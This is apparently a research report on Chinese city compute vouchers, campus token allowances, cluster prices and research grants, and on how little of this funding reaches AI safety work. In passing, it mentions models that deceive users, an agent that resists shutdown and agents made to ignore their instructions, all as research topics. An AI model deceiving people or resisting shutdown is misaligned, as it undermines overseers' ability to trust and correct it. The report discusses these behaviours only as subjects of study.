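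For a university using a local voucher, the indirect effect is probably larger. Shenzhen's voucher is already of little use for renting computing abroad, because the city's approved providers need a Chinese telecoms licence. But if companies lose their foreign computing, they will look for more in China, and laboratories that need Nvidia chips will have to compete with them for a limited stock.

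## Where else do university researchers get computing?

Many researchers get computing without a voucher, from their own university or a city-founded research institute. A campus cluster is often the cheapest option for a small experiment. The free allowances that universities began handing out in 2026 mostly cover access to finished models, which is enough for some research but not for training a model or studying its internals.

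### The free allowances of 2026

At least eight universities gave staff and students free AI computing in 2026, according to 上游新闻's *多所高校向学生发放免费算力，1亿Token能干什么？* (2026). The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, began doing so in May. Sixth Tone's *A Chinese University's New Weekly Allowance* (2026) incorrectly dates the start of the trend to the autumn, several months later.

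The table draws mainly on 张 (2026), in *高校向学生发Token*, and on 魏.

| University | What each person gets | Who supplies or pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| USTC | 100 million tokens a day; unused tokens expire | the university; any outside funding is unclear |
| Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | up to 100 million tokens a week | the university, China Mobile and donors |
| Tongji | credits worth 100 million tokens a week | unclear |
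| Tsinghua | 1,000 yuan of tokens, chips or cloud servers | the university with partner companies |
| Peking | 3,000 credits a month on a coding agent, for a year | the university with Alibaba Cloud |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | an account with its own virtual server, for about 10,000 new students | the campus computing centre |
| Hunan | 2 million tokens a day | the national supercomputing centre in Changsha |

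The token allowances are worth less than their size suggests. An engineer showed 上游新闻 a bill from the model developer DeepSeek of 3.57 yuan for about 14 million tokens. At that rate, 100 million tokens cost about 25 yuan. They would cost 99 yuan at the rate of China Telecom's cheapest plan, which charges 9.9 yuan for 10 million. Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026) values USTC's daily allowance at several dozen yuan, which is between those two figures.

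Most people also use only a small part of their token allowance. By early September, USTC's platform had 12,000 users and processed more than 30 billion tokens a day, according to 虎嗅网's *大学开始发Token，这届打工人有点危险* (2026). That is about 2.5 million tokens per user a day, or a fortieth of the allowance. At DeepSeek's price, the platform's daily use would cost about 7,500 yuan, or 2.7 million yuan a year. If all 12,000 users used their full allowance, it would cost about 110 million yuan a year.

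A university can therefore sustain a large allowance only while most people leave it unused. The Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST(GZ), installed DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 and let more than 130 campus teams use them for free. Growing demand then strained its chips, and it decided to start charging on the principle of "user pays", according to *Adjustment of Fee Model for DeepSeek & Qwen API Services*. A group planning a two-year study around free tokens should budget for possible charges.

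Tsinghua's scheme has a fixed budget. The university and its partners will release 10 million yuan a year for three years, enough for 10,000 full allowances of 1,000 yuan each year. Tsinghua has more than 50,000 students, not counting staff, so either many of them won't claim or the money will run out early in the year. The partner companies presumably hope that some students will become paying customers, though neither 张 nor 魏 names the companies.

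Shanghai University of Finance and Economics gets its basic computing from Kuangshi No. 1, a facility it built with China Mobile, and supplements this with its own platform and donations, according to 신화통신's *매주 1억 토큰 쏜다...中 상하이재경대, 교직원∙학생에게 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 서비스 제공* (2026). Since an upgrade in July, the facility has handled more than 7,300 teaching and research tasks.

Some of the conditions could affect research. Peking University takes back an account that uses less than a third of its monthly credits, so a doctoral student who runs tests in March and writes them up in April may have to apply again in May. It also bars users from processing secret or sensitive data. Tsinghua limits its vouchers to the claimant's own non-profit study and research and forbids cyberattacks. A group testing whether a model can break into a sealed dummy server would be wise to ask first, even though the test attacks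 no one.

### Access to models and access to chips

Most of these allowances let a researcher send text to a model through an API and read the reply. That is enough to study how a model behaves. Suppose a group wants to know how often four models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. It writes 500 conversations, runs each one 20 times on every model, and uses about 2,000 tokens per run:

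500 × 20 × 4 × 2,000 = 80 million tokens

This is less than one day's allowance for one person at USTC, and would cost about 20 yuan at DeepSeek's price. Campus tokens therefore meet a need in behavioural research that Shenzhen's training voucher does not, although meeting it costs little.

The choice of models limits researchers more than the number of tokens does. USTC offers DeepSeek-V4, GLM5.2, the Qwen series and other mainstream models. Researchers who want to compare these with the leading American models would need to get access elsewhere. A university may also replace a model with a newer version during a study, so researchers need to record which version produced each answer.

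An API does not normally give access to a model's internal activity. To see how a model represents a false statement, or to switch off part of the network and see what changes, a researcher needs a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and chips to run it on. Training a model on new data to study the effect also requires chips, unless the API provider offers training as a service.

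A few of the campus schemes do cover computing for research. Tsinghua's 1,000 yuan can pay for GPUs, the chips most AI research uses. At the illustrative price of 200 yuan per card-day, it buys five card-days, enough to examine a small model but not to train a large one. Staff at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics can apply for computing for a particular research project, including model training.

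The scheme at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications is harder to classify. Each student can configure a private virtual server, and the university does not charge by the token, according to 第一财经's *大学开始发Token了，算力平台成高校“新基建”* (2026). But the models come preinstalled, and if they run on shared machines rather than on the student's own server, the student still sees only their replies.

Researchers with no suitable campus service can try the National Supercomputing Internet, a state platform that connects computing centres. *DeepSeek V4 Flash API launches on China's National Supercomputing Internet* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the platform added DeepSeek-V4-Flash in August 2026, offering it through an API, as a download, and in an online notebook where developers can fine-tune it. The download is the useful option for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside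 a model, if the group has chips with enough memory to hold it.

### What a small experiment costs on a campus cluster

Hangzhou Dianzi University (杭州电子科技大学) publishes its computing centre's prices. In 2026, its staff and students pay 3 yuan an hour for an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, and outside users pay 6 yuan. These prices are for shared use, in which a job waits in a queue until a chip is free.

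Suppose a safety group wants to know whether training a model to flatter users also changes how it represents true and false statements. The group fine-tunes a free eight-billion-parameter model 20 times on different data, training only a small set of added parameters. Each run takes eight hours on one chip. Recording the models' internal activity and fitting classifiers takes another 40 chip-hours, so the experiment needs 200 chip-hours and costs an internal user 600 yuan.

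Commercial prices are harder to find. In April 2024 Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2024) invited bids to supply 64 GPUs for 120 days, with a budget of 2.8 million yuan. That comes to 184,320 chip-hours at about 15.2 yuan each. The budget is two years old, and it is not known whether anyone paid this price. It also covers storage, software and technical support, and the chips may not be A100s. The table therefore also uses the illustrative price of 200 yuan per card-day.

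| Where the group rents | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Dianzi, internal user | 3.00 yuan | 600 yuan |
| Hangzhou Dianzi, outside user | 6.00 yuan | 1,200 yuan |
| Commercial, at 200 yuan per card-day, after a 50% voucher | 4.17 yuan | 833 yuan |
| Commercial, at Tsinghua's 2024 budget, after a 50% voucher | 7.60 yuan | 1,519 yuan |

The campus cluster is cheaper than either commercial rental, even after the city pays half the rental fee. With a 50 percent voucher, a commercial provider would be cheaper than the campus cluster only if it charged less than 6 yuan per card-hour, or 144 yuan per card-day, before the discount.

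The group could not get a voucher for this experiment. The full commercial bill would be about 1,700 to 3,000 yuan, far below the minimums in Shenzhen's 2025 rules and Beijing's development zone. Hangzhou, where the cluster is, does not offer its voucher to universities.

The internal discount works much like a 50 percent voucher, except that researchers don't have to file a contract or wait for the city's money. The university pays for the discount in some form, probably by covering the cost of the machines. The price list does not show whether even the outside price covers that cost, so these figures indicate what a researcher pays rather than what the computing costs.

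Researchers with steady work can save money by renting an A100 for their own use at 1,500 yuan a month, which is cheaper than the hourly price if they use it for more than 500 hours, or about 21 days. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, costs half as much as the A100 on either plan. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a 4090 can run it and record its activity. Two days of this would cost 72 yuan at the hourly price.

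Storage may be a tighter limit than chips for interpretability work. The centre gives each team 200 gigabytes free and caps the total at one terabyte. A typical eight-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Saving all of them for 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, at two bytes per number, takes about 1.3 terabytes, which is over the cap. Saving only the numbers for the last token of each text takes less than three gigabytes. Most groups could plan their experiments to stay under the cap, but they should do so before they start recording.

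### When the experiment is larger

The ten training runs described earlier, each using 64 chips for five days, need 76,800 chip-hours. They would cost 230,400 yuan at Hangzhou Dianzi's hourly price, or 192,000 yuan if the chips were rented by the month for two months. With Shenzhen's voucher, the university's share was 320,000 yuan at 200 yuan per card-day.

The campus price is lower still, but it only helps if the chips are available. Hangzhou Dianzi's list does not give the number of A100s, and only a large university cluster could give one group 64 of them for two months. If the model is too large for the memory of the 40-gigabyte version, the runs may also be slower or need more chips. Campus clusters probably can't replace vouchers and outside institutes for large experiments.

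Tsinghua, a leading university, also has to rent computing. In 2024 it issued a tender to rent 64 GPUs for training and testing multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and it refused bids for imported services. Tsinghua could not have claimed Beijing's voucher, which excluded universities, but a university in Shenzhen with the same bill could have applied for up to 1.4 million yuan.

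Some universities have built much larger systems. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Zhiyuan No. 1 is the largest university AI cluster built on Chinese technology, according to Yicai Global. Southeast University in Nanjing has a centre that uses only Chinese equipment. Sichuan University is working with China Unicom on a data centre and a network linking its four campuses.

Hangzhou Dianzi offers its researchers Chinese chips on campus. A card from T-Head (平头哥), Alibaba's chip business, costs the same 3 yuan an hour as the A100 but has 96 gigabytes of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one T-Head card but would need two of the A100s. The T-Head card could halve the bill for a group studying models of that size if the group's code runs at a similar speed.

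### Free hours for papers, and hours from companies

Hangzhou Dianzi also gives free computing to researchers who acknowledge the centre in a published paper. An article in *Nature* or *Science* earns 10,000 A100-hours, worth 30,000 yuan at the internal price. An article in the top quarter of journals in its field earns 500 hours, and a conference paper indexed by EI, which covers engineering research, earns 100.

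This scale does not suit AI researchers well, since they publish much of their best work at conferences. If the university treats a leading machine-learning conference as an ordinary EI conference, the reward for a paper there covers half of the 200-hour experiment, while the reward for an article in a top-quarter journal covers two and a half such experiments. The research office may rank some conferences higher, so a group should check its classification. But at these prices, the reward is too small to change where many people publish.

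Companies sometimes give computing hours directly to research groups. HKUST(GZ)'s *Resource Giveaway based on the "Million Computing Hours Scientific Research Public Welfare Activity"* describes vouchers that a China Unicom subsidiary and Paratera, a Beijing computing company, offer to groups at Guangdong universities. These company promotions are separate from any city voucher. The vouchers are valid for three months, which suits a group that has its code ready, but a group that still has to collect its data could easily let them expire.

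### Institutes that cities have founded

Cities also pay for research computing by founding institutes and buying machines for them. The best-known institutes in the five places are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. They opened between 2017 and 2020 with support from their local governments. Zhejiang University and Alibaba also helped found Zhejiang Lab, and the science ministry backed BAAI. Each institute's accounts still need to be checked to see how much it now receives from its city, its province and the central government.

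Shanghai offers new AI institutes up to 500 million yuan over three to five years, which is 100 million to 167 million yuan a year at the maximum. By comparison, Tsinghua's campus vouchers, which serve the whole university, total 10 million yuan.

If an institute received 100 million yuan a year and spent a fifth of it renting chips at 200 yuan per card-day, it could rent 100,000 card-days. That would keep about 274 chips busy all year, or be enough to repeat the ten-run experiment 31 times. The one-fifth share is invented, and institutes also have to pay for salaries and buildings, but the example shows why a link with an institute can be worth more to a professor than a voucher.

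Such an institute can sometimes get a voucher as well. Beijing's economy and informatization bureau reserves its 50 percent rate for new-type R&D institutions working on topics such as world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change), robots, AI for science and agents. The list is open-ended but does not name AI safety.

### How university researchers use the institutes' machines

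A university laboratory normally needs a person or project in common with an institute to use its cluster. It can't just send a job and ask for a discount, as it would with a commercial provider.

Some professors hold joint appointments at a university and the institute. Gao Wen, for example, directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and is also a professor at Peking University. These professors can lead a project at the institute and run it on the institute's chips without a rental contract or minimum bill. Whether their university students can use the same account depends on the institute's rules.

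Students can also get access to a research institute's computing through a joint doctorate. The student registers at a university, which awards the degree, and does much of the research at the institute, usually with a supervisor in each place. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory both train students this way. For a student who wants to work on large models, a joint doctorate may be more useful than any campus computing allowance, because the institute provides engineers and adapted code as well as chips.

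Shared projects with an institute are the most open route, since they require neither a second job nor a place on a doctoral programme. The university group contributes a method or a dataset, the institute runs the large experiments, and both sign the paper. But the institute must want the result. A safety group trying to show that the institute's own model deceives its users may find it harder to get access to chips than a group trying to make the model faster.

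It is also not yet known how many university researchers use each institute's machines or how many chip-hours they receive. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the institutes add much to university computing overall or mainly help a few well-connected professors.

### Which institutes work on safety

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the clearest record of research on the risks of advanced AI, which this report counts as safety research. In July 2025 it published a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and a companion report on tests of models for dangers including deception, manipulation and self-replication.

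In March 2024, BAAI also hosted Chinese and foreign scientists in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced a joint statement on limits that AI development should not cross. BAAI's recent papers would be a better guide to how much computing it gives to safety, because published experiments are stronger evidence of a research programme than hosting a meeting. Papers from Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab also remain to be checked.

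The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the only one of the five with safety in its name. It opened in 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Its budget, the city government's exact role in funding it, and how much computing it controls still need to be confirmed. A safety institute might have far fewer chips than a general laboratory, in which case its university partners would gain collaborators and research topics but little computing.

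A new safety centre might use Shanghai's subsidy for service platforms, including those for safety or security (安全) governance. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the subsidy covers up to half of a project's approved investment, with a maximum of 20 million yuan. To receive the full amount, a centre for testing models would need a project of at least 40 million yuan and would have to raise the rest itself. A university group without backing from a company or an institute would struggle to raise that much.

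There is no reliable figure for how many of the institutes' safety authors also hold university posts. The affiliations on their 2025 and 2026 papers would give a first estimate, but a simple count would exaggerate how far the institutes' money reaches university staff. A doctoral student on a joint programme and a professor with two jobs can both list a university and an institute, but only the professor holds a university post. A simple count would also include Zeng, even though the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs a university, is not one itself.

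## How do local industrial goals shape which university research is funded?

Cities influence university research by choosing which topics to fund and requiring companies to share the cost. In the 2025 and 2026 research calls that could be checked, all from Shanghai and Shenzhen, six AI topics include safety, security, robustness or explainability as a problem to solve or a separate line of research. None of the six explicitly includes work on aligning or controlling advanced AI, although some are broad enough to allow it.

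### The main research grants

Key R&D programmes pay for technology that local industry wants. The science and technology bureau publishes a list of topics, often with performance targets, and applicants propose ways to meet them. Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) listed 21 topics in *2025年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南* (2025), its call for information technology. Only companies could apply for ten of them. On most of the others, a company leading a project had to put in two yuan of its own for every yuan it requested, but a university did not. Experts reviewed applications remotely in a single round, and the commission checks funded projects against milestones.

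Major science and technology projects (科技重大专项) concentrate money on a short list of tasks. In *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026), Jiangsu, which is outside the five places, chose six AI tasks covering industry-specific models, agents and robots. The province sets detailed targets. For example, one model has to be at least 20 percent more accurate than a general model on the same data and respond within 50 milliseconds.

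Natural science foundations fund more basic research, but a city may still choose the topics. 深圳市科技创新局, Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau, designed its 2026 call for key projects around the city's "20+8" clusters of strategic and future industries. It planned up to 63 projects, with one for each of 53 topics with fixed content and ten across three topics on which applicants propose their own approach.

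Shanghai also has a basic research programme for large models, which the commission runs with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They set nine technical topics in *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）* (2025) and asked for no matching funds. The laboratory then negotiates the targets and tests with each winning team. A team that can't reach agreement loses its project, so the laboratory helps decide both the topics and what counts as success.

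| Call | Largest grant per project | Must a company take part? | Applicant's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen key industry R&D, 2026 | 30 million yuan | yes, if a university leads | at least equal to the grant |
| Shenzhen natural science key projects, 2026 | 2 million yuan | unknown | unknown |
| Shanghai key technology, 2025 | 7 million yuan | on 10 of 21 topics | usually twice the grant if a company leads |
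| Shanghai large-model basic research, 2025 | 500,000 yuan, then 1 million for the best | no | none |

If the Shanghai commission had funded every key technology project at its maximum, it would have spent 90 million yuan. Only companies could compete for 39 million of that, while universities and companies could both compete for the other 51 million.

### Shenzhen's key industry programme

深圳市科技创新局 opened its 2026 key industry programme to twelve fields:

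- semiconductors and integrated circuits
- high-end equipment and instruments
- commercial space
- low-altitude aircraft and systems
- AI and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or other physical machine)
- new energy
- advanced materials
- new drugs and medical devices
- biomanufacturing
- optical computing and optical information
- brain-computer interfaces
- sustainable development

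The ceiling is 30 million yuan per project, but the bureau can set a lower one for each topic.

A company can apply alone, but a university that leads a project needs at least one Shenzhen company as a partner. The project leader must work full-time at the university and have been born in 1970 or later. Each university may lead only two applications a year across all twelve fields. An AI safety group that wants to lead a project must therefore first compete with its own university's chip, battery and drug researchers for one of those two applications.

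The matching-money rule is a bigger obstacle. Together, the partners must contribute at least as much as they request. The leader's share of that contribution must be at least as large as its share of the grant, which must be at least as large as any other partner's.

A university that leads a 10 million yuan project with one company has to take at least half of the grant, so it has to find at least 5 million yuan of its own. That money can't come from national, provincial or city funds. According to the bureau's checklist, the application system checks the totals automatically, and reviewers check whether the university has explained where its money comes from. A laboratory with industry contracts or donations might be able to raise this money, but one funded only by government grants could not.

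The university can avoid the problem by letting the company lead. The company could then supply all 10 million yuan of matching money and still give the university up to half of the grant, or 5 million yuan. At that split, the company would spend 10 million yuan of its own to get 5 million from the city, so it would presumably agree only if it wanted the results.

A start-up founded by the professor would struggle to replace the company as leader, because the leader normally needs annual revenue, R&D spending or a bank balance of at least twice the grant, which here means 20 million yuan. The bureau can waive this requirement for companies and teams that have recently moved to Shenzhen.

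The bureau doesn't count government money as self-raised funds in this programme, so a university has some reason to expect that government money won't count towards its half of a compute voucher contract either.

District officials check each application first, and the city then arranges an expert review and a site visit. An applicant's academic, technical and economic targets may not be lower than those in the topic guide. These targets become part of the contract, and the bureau uses them to judge the finished project. Experts who advised on the guide may not apply in the same field, so a safety researcher who helped persuade the bureau to add a topic could not apply for it.

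### Safety in Shenzhen's AI topics

深圳市科技创新局 lists seven directions under AI and embodied intelligence: computing hardware, algorithms and models, agents, datasets, robot components, robotic hands, and control of the robot's body. Safety or security appears in three of them:

- Under algorithms and models, the bureau supports explainability techniques (可解释技术), privacy-preserving and secure computing (隐私与安全计算), and model safety and evaluation (模型安全与评测).
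- Under agents, it supports cybersecurity for agents (智能体网络安全), including trustworthiness, data management and privacy protection.
- Under control of the robot's body, it supports safe interaction, testing and evaluation (安全交互和检测评估) for robots.

The phrase "model safety and evaluation" is the most useful to an academic safety group. It could cover tests of whether a model deceives its users or whether it produces banned content. The bureau's list gives no budgets or targets. Those belong in the numbered topic guide, which could not be found, so it is unclear whether model safety got its own project.

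The direction on agents also includes agents that learn autonomously and improve themselves (自我进化). The bureau asks for safety work there only in response to "new cybersecurity threats", though a group could also propose to study the separate problem of whether a self-improving agent continues to do what people want.

### How closely the calls follow city plans

Shenzhen's research topics closely match its industrial plans. The city's new five-year plan names AI devices, the low-altitude economy, embodied robots, the marine economy and commercial space as emerging pillar industries, according to GMT8 Press' *Shenzhen's "15th Five-Year Plan" outline* (2026). All but the marine economy have a clear counterpart among the twelve fields, and the natural science call covers the marine economy with groups of projects on deep-sea mining and offshore energy.

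The city's AI plan for 2025 and 2026 sets business targets of more than 3,000 AI companies, more than ten "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) and industry growth above 20 percent a year. The plan, as reprinted by the trade news site Laoyaoba (2025), also calls for making large models more trustworthy and reliable, in one phrase of a long passage on chips, robots and more capable models.

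Investment follows the same priorities. Shenzhen and its districts raised 4.5 billion yuan in 2025, mainly for AI models, robot parts and complete robots, according to 环球网. The money is for investment, not research grants, but it gives university engineers another reason to work on robots.

Beijing's economy and informatization bureau requires every project in the city's 2026 compute voucher program to fit the AI priorities in the city's high-tech industry plan for 2021 to 2025. For research institutes, it names world models, embodied intelligence, AI for science and agents.

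In the city's "AI+" plan, translated into English in CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), robotics is the first of five flagship areas and scientific research is the first of ten pilot areas. Agents appear within several areas, such as health care and science. World models have no heading of their own, so the voucher's four topics do not exactly match the plan.

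Content security is the only safety heading among the plan's fifteen areas. The city wanted a large model to review text, images, audio and video automatically, and put the internet regulator and the police in charge. The plan offered major projects up to 50 million yuan. A university could contribute to such a system, but content filtering falls outside the definition of AI safety used here.

Shanghai's economy and informatization commission set broader priorities for its 2026 vouchers, including smart devices, autonomous driving, embodied intelligence, AI for science and one-person companies. Its 2025 measures had already offered money for robots and for "100 teams, 100 projects", a programme that supports AI for science. The city's April 2026 digital economy plan also lists the programme, whose aims include creating new companies, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026).

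### Do cities copy the central government?

AI for science is probably the clearest case of a shared priority. The first national AI call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), starts with agents that can form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. It also encourages local governments and the market to add resources. Beijing, Shanghai and Hunan all support AI for science in their 2026 documents. Embodied robots are an equally common priority, included by Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jiangsu, and by Guangdong in its AI plan, according to GMT8 Press' *Guangdong* (2026).

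The economists Fang, Li and Lu (2025) studied this kind of copying on a much larger scale in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*. They used language models to analyse about 3 million central, provincial and city documents from 2000 to 2022, recording each industrial policy's goals, target industries and tools, such as subsidies. They examined how priorities pass down from the central government and spread between regions, and found signs of overcapacity and of industries in unsuitable places.

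Their work helps explain why so many cities want robots at the same time. But it covers industrial policy in general and ends before the current AI funding calls, so it can't show whether safety research lost money as a result.

Cities also seem to copy national research priorities selectively. The National Natural Science Foundation of China has a research plan for explainable and general-purpose AI. Its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), describes poor robustness and poor explainability as basic scientific problems with current AI. Shanghai has taken up these problems in a few small topics. None of the 16 computing and AI topics in Shenzhen's natural science call is about either problem.

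Shenzhen may spend more on turning national research into local products than on the 63 natural science projects. In 2026, 深圳市科技创新局 will support up to 40 projects that commercialize the results of national programmes, with up to 10 million yuan each. Only companies may lead these projects, and each company must sign an agreement with the organization that led the national project. The agreement must include economic targets to meet in Shenzhen. The scheme could cost up to 400 million yuan, compared with at most 120 million for the natural science projects.

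### Counting the safety topics

The table covers research calls from 2025 and 2026. It includes topics that identify the safety, security, robustness or explainability of AI as a problem to solve or a separate line of research. It leaves out two Shanghai large-model topics, on agent planning and robot manipulation, that list robustness only as one quality of a more capable system. Several topics could fit more than one category, so their placement is a judgement.

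| Call | Topic | What the city asks for | Budget | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai large-model basic research, 2025 | 5 | models whose outputs people can explain and trace to a source | up to two projects at 500,000 yuan | robustness of products |
| Shanghai large-model basic research, 2025 | 9 | detecting AI-generated content and identifying the model behind it | up to two projects at 500,000 yuan | content filtering |
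| Shanghai key technology, 2025 | 3, direction 1 | new AI methods inspired by science, to address robustness, energy efficiency and explainability | up to ten projects at 500,000 yuan | robustness of products |
| Shenzhen key industry R&D, 2026 | AI, direction 2 | explainability, secure computing, model safety and evaluation | unknown | evaluation platforms; data security |
| Shenzhen key industry R&D, 2026 | AI, direction 3 | cybersecurity and privacy for agents | unknown | data security |
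| Shenzhen key industry R&D, 2026 | AI, direction 7 | safe interaction and testing for robots | unknown | robustness of products |

Alignment and control is not the closest category for any topic. The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐, appears once in the Shanghai key technology call, where it refers to matching up sensors in time and space in equipment that records human arm and hand movements.

The three Shanghai topics were worth up to 7 million yuan, about 7 percent of the 99 million available for technical research in the two calls. The 7 percent figure is a generous estimate, because a team could win money under the largest topic by making AI more energy-efficient. The other two topics were worth 2 million, or 2 percent. In the large-model programme, the best project on each topic can receive a second grant of 1 million yuan.

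Several other documents contain related items that don't belong in the count:

- Shenzhen's natural science call uses 安全 in the titles of three of its seven groups of projects, but they concern soil and water, buildings and environmental health.
- Shenzhen's 2026 social science list, *深圳市哲学社会科学规划2026年度课题指南*, includes the ethics of relations between people and machines. A philosopher could use this topic to study AI, but it is not part of an AI call.
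- Shanghai's 2026 call for "AI+" and AI-for-science projects has no safety topic.
- 上海启源国资创新策源公益基金会, a Shanghai foundation for research linked to state-owned companies, offers up to 1 million yuan for a factory-planning model that must obey safety constraints. The foundation is not a government department.

The count leaves out the research grant calls of Beijing's science and technology commission and natural science foundation, and those of Zhejiang and Guangdong provinces, because these could not be found. It also leaves out Shanghai's 2026 successors to its two research calls. These calls may contain safety topics, so the counts for Beijing, Zhejiang and Guangdong are unknown, not zero.

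A local government can name the subject explicitly. Hunan, an inland province outside the five places, asks for research on the "built-in safety" of large models (大模型内生安全) in *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*. The term could mean security against attack as well as alignment, but it at least concerns the model itself.

### How a target can favour one kind of research

One of Shanghai's 2025 key technology topics, open to universities, offered up to 3 million yuan for an AI model that runs on a robot. The model had to have more than a billion parameters, run on a module whose core parts were all made in China, and succeed at least 90 percent of the time on tasks it had already seen.

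Suppose two university teams start with the same robot, which completes 85 percent of its familiar tasks. The first team raises the figure to 92 percent by improving the training data. The second leaves it at 85 percent but builds a monitor that detects most failures on unfamiliar tasks before the robot moves. Only the first team meets the target, although the second team's monitor might prevent more injuries.

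The second team could still apply if it also improved performance on familiar tasks. But the safety work would then be an extra, and the team would have an incentive to drop it if time ran short.

Some calls go further and require sales. In a 2026 call for elderly-care technology, which is not an AI call, Shanghai's science and technology commission asks for a wearable rehabilitation device that helps at least 500 people and reaches the market. Only a company may apply, together with a care home or rehabilitation centre.

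Shanghai's economy and informatization commission also asks applicants to "100 teams, 100 projects" to describe the market prospects of their results and explain how the project will help industry. It wants applications with "high output, high return, high added value" (高产出、高回报、高附加值) and asks whether the project will create new companies. A chemist whose model finds better battery materials can answer these questions more easily than a researcher who has found that a popular model's output conceals its errors, even if that finding matters to every company that uses the model.

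Numerical targets can also serve safety. A city could ask for a test that catches 90 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of honest ones. It would first need an agreed set of deceptive answers to test against, and producing that set is itself a research problem. Success rates for robots are easier to define, which may be part of the reason they appear so often.

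A weak safety target can also do little good. The Shanghai foundation lets its factory-planning model break safety constraints in up to 5 percent of outputs. A factory that used the model for 200 decisions a day could have ten violations and still be within the limit. The team might get below 5 percent by adding a program that blocks bad plans, without learning why the model proposed them.

### Do industrial goals crowd out safety research?

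Industrial goals put research without a local product at a disadvantage in Shenzhen. A university that leads a key industry project needs a company partner and non-government money, and each university can submit only two applications. A study of how large models represent false statements could meet these conditions, but a company would need a reason to pay for it.

The claim that industrial targets crowd out safety research is harder to support, because it assumes the city would otherwise have funded that research. Shenzhen created this programme to support industry, and without the targets it might have spent the money on factories or not spent it at all. Researchers can also apply for national grants, including those for explainable AI. Evidence that safety researchers moved to robotics for the funding would make a stronger case for crowding out, but no study of the five places appears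 to have measured this.

Shanghai's 2025 key technology call suggests that local industrial goals don't determine all funding. The commission set aside up to ten of its 32 possible projects for a broad topic covering robustness, efficiency and explainability. These projects needed no matching money, company partner or numerical target. Their leaders had to be 35 or under, so young academics with unusual ideas about explainability had a real chance of funding.

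But the grants were small. Ten projects at 500,000 yuan total 5 million, less than 6 percent of the call's maximum budget. Each project also had only a year. If a group spent its whole grant renting chips at 200 yuan per card-day, it would get 2,500 card-days, fewer than the 3,200 needed for the ten training runs described earlier. It probably couldn't use Shanghai's compute voucher to cover the rest, because projects with other city funding are excluded.

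The main evidence that safety is itself an industrial goal is Shanghai's support for platforms that provide safety governance, testing and other services. Such a platform can receive up to 20 million yuan, forty times as much as one of the 500,000 yuan research grants. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission lists these platforms as services to industry. A university might qualify by offering companies independent tests of their models, but a purely theoretical project would not.

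Shanghai treats safety as part of its AI industry, but the same measures offer more for other goals. AI-for-science projects can get up to 70 percent of their costs covered, with a maximum of 50 million yuan. Companies that sell enough robots or similar products can receive 5 percent of the contract value as a reward, up to 5 million yuan.

Demand for secure products may create more opportunities. The same commission's 2026 cybersecurity catalogue lists protection for AI and agents among 14 priority areas. Developers have to own the intellectual property, demonstrate their product and show that it is competitive or has industrial potential. A group that discovers a way to make agents ignore their instructions could not submit the discovery alone, but it might submit a tool that blocks the attack.

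Jiangsu's major project guide also combines safety with commercial goals. Besides setting targets for accuracy and speed, the province wants industry models to be "safe and trustworthy, compliant and controllable" (安全可信、合规可控). A hospital or factory is unlikely to buy a model it can't trust, which gives companies a reason to pay for research on reliability. They have less reason to pay for research on dangers their products don't yet pose, such as an agent that resists being shut down.

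Judging by the available calls, the industrial-goal account explains the support for content detection, agent security and product testing. The crowding-out account better explains why none of the six topics covers long-term research on alignment and control. A safety group can improve its chances by presenting a project as model evaluation or robot safety, if that describes the work accurately. It would still need a company willing to publish results that might make its own product look unsafe.

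## How much reaches academic AI safety groups?

There is too little evidence to estimate, even roughly, how much local voucher money reaches academic AI safety groups, but the amount is probably small. Of six leading universities where such groups work, only one clearly qualifies for its city's compute voucher, and that voucher excludes much of what the groups do. They may get more from local research grants and ordinary university funding.

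### What an estimate would need

An estimate for one city would multiply four numbers:

safety money = voucher budget × share redeemed × universities' share × safety share

The share redeemed is the fraction of the budget that the city eventually pays out. The universities' share is the fraction of those payments that covers university computing, and the safety share is the fraction of that computing used for AI safety research.

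| Scheme | Voucher budget | Share redeemed | Universities' share | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | up to 500 million yuan a year | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan in total | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Beijing, main voucher | unknown | unknown | zero under the rules | none |
| Beijing, development zone | 100 million yuan a year | unknown | unknown | unknown |
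| Hangzhou, city voucher | 250 million yuan a year | unknown | zero under the 2024 rules | none |
| Wenzhou | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Guangzhou | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The zeros apply only to claims by universities themselves. A new-type R&D institution in Beijing or a professor's start-up could still claim in its own name, and might use some of the computing for safety research.

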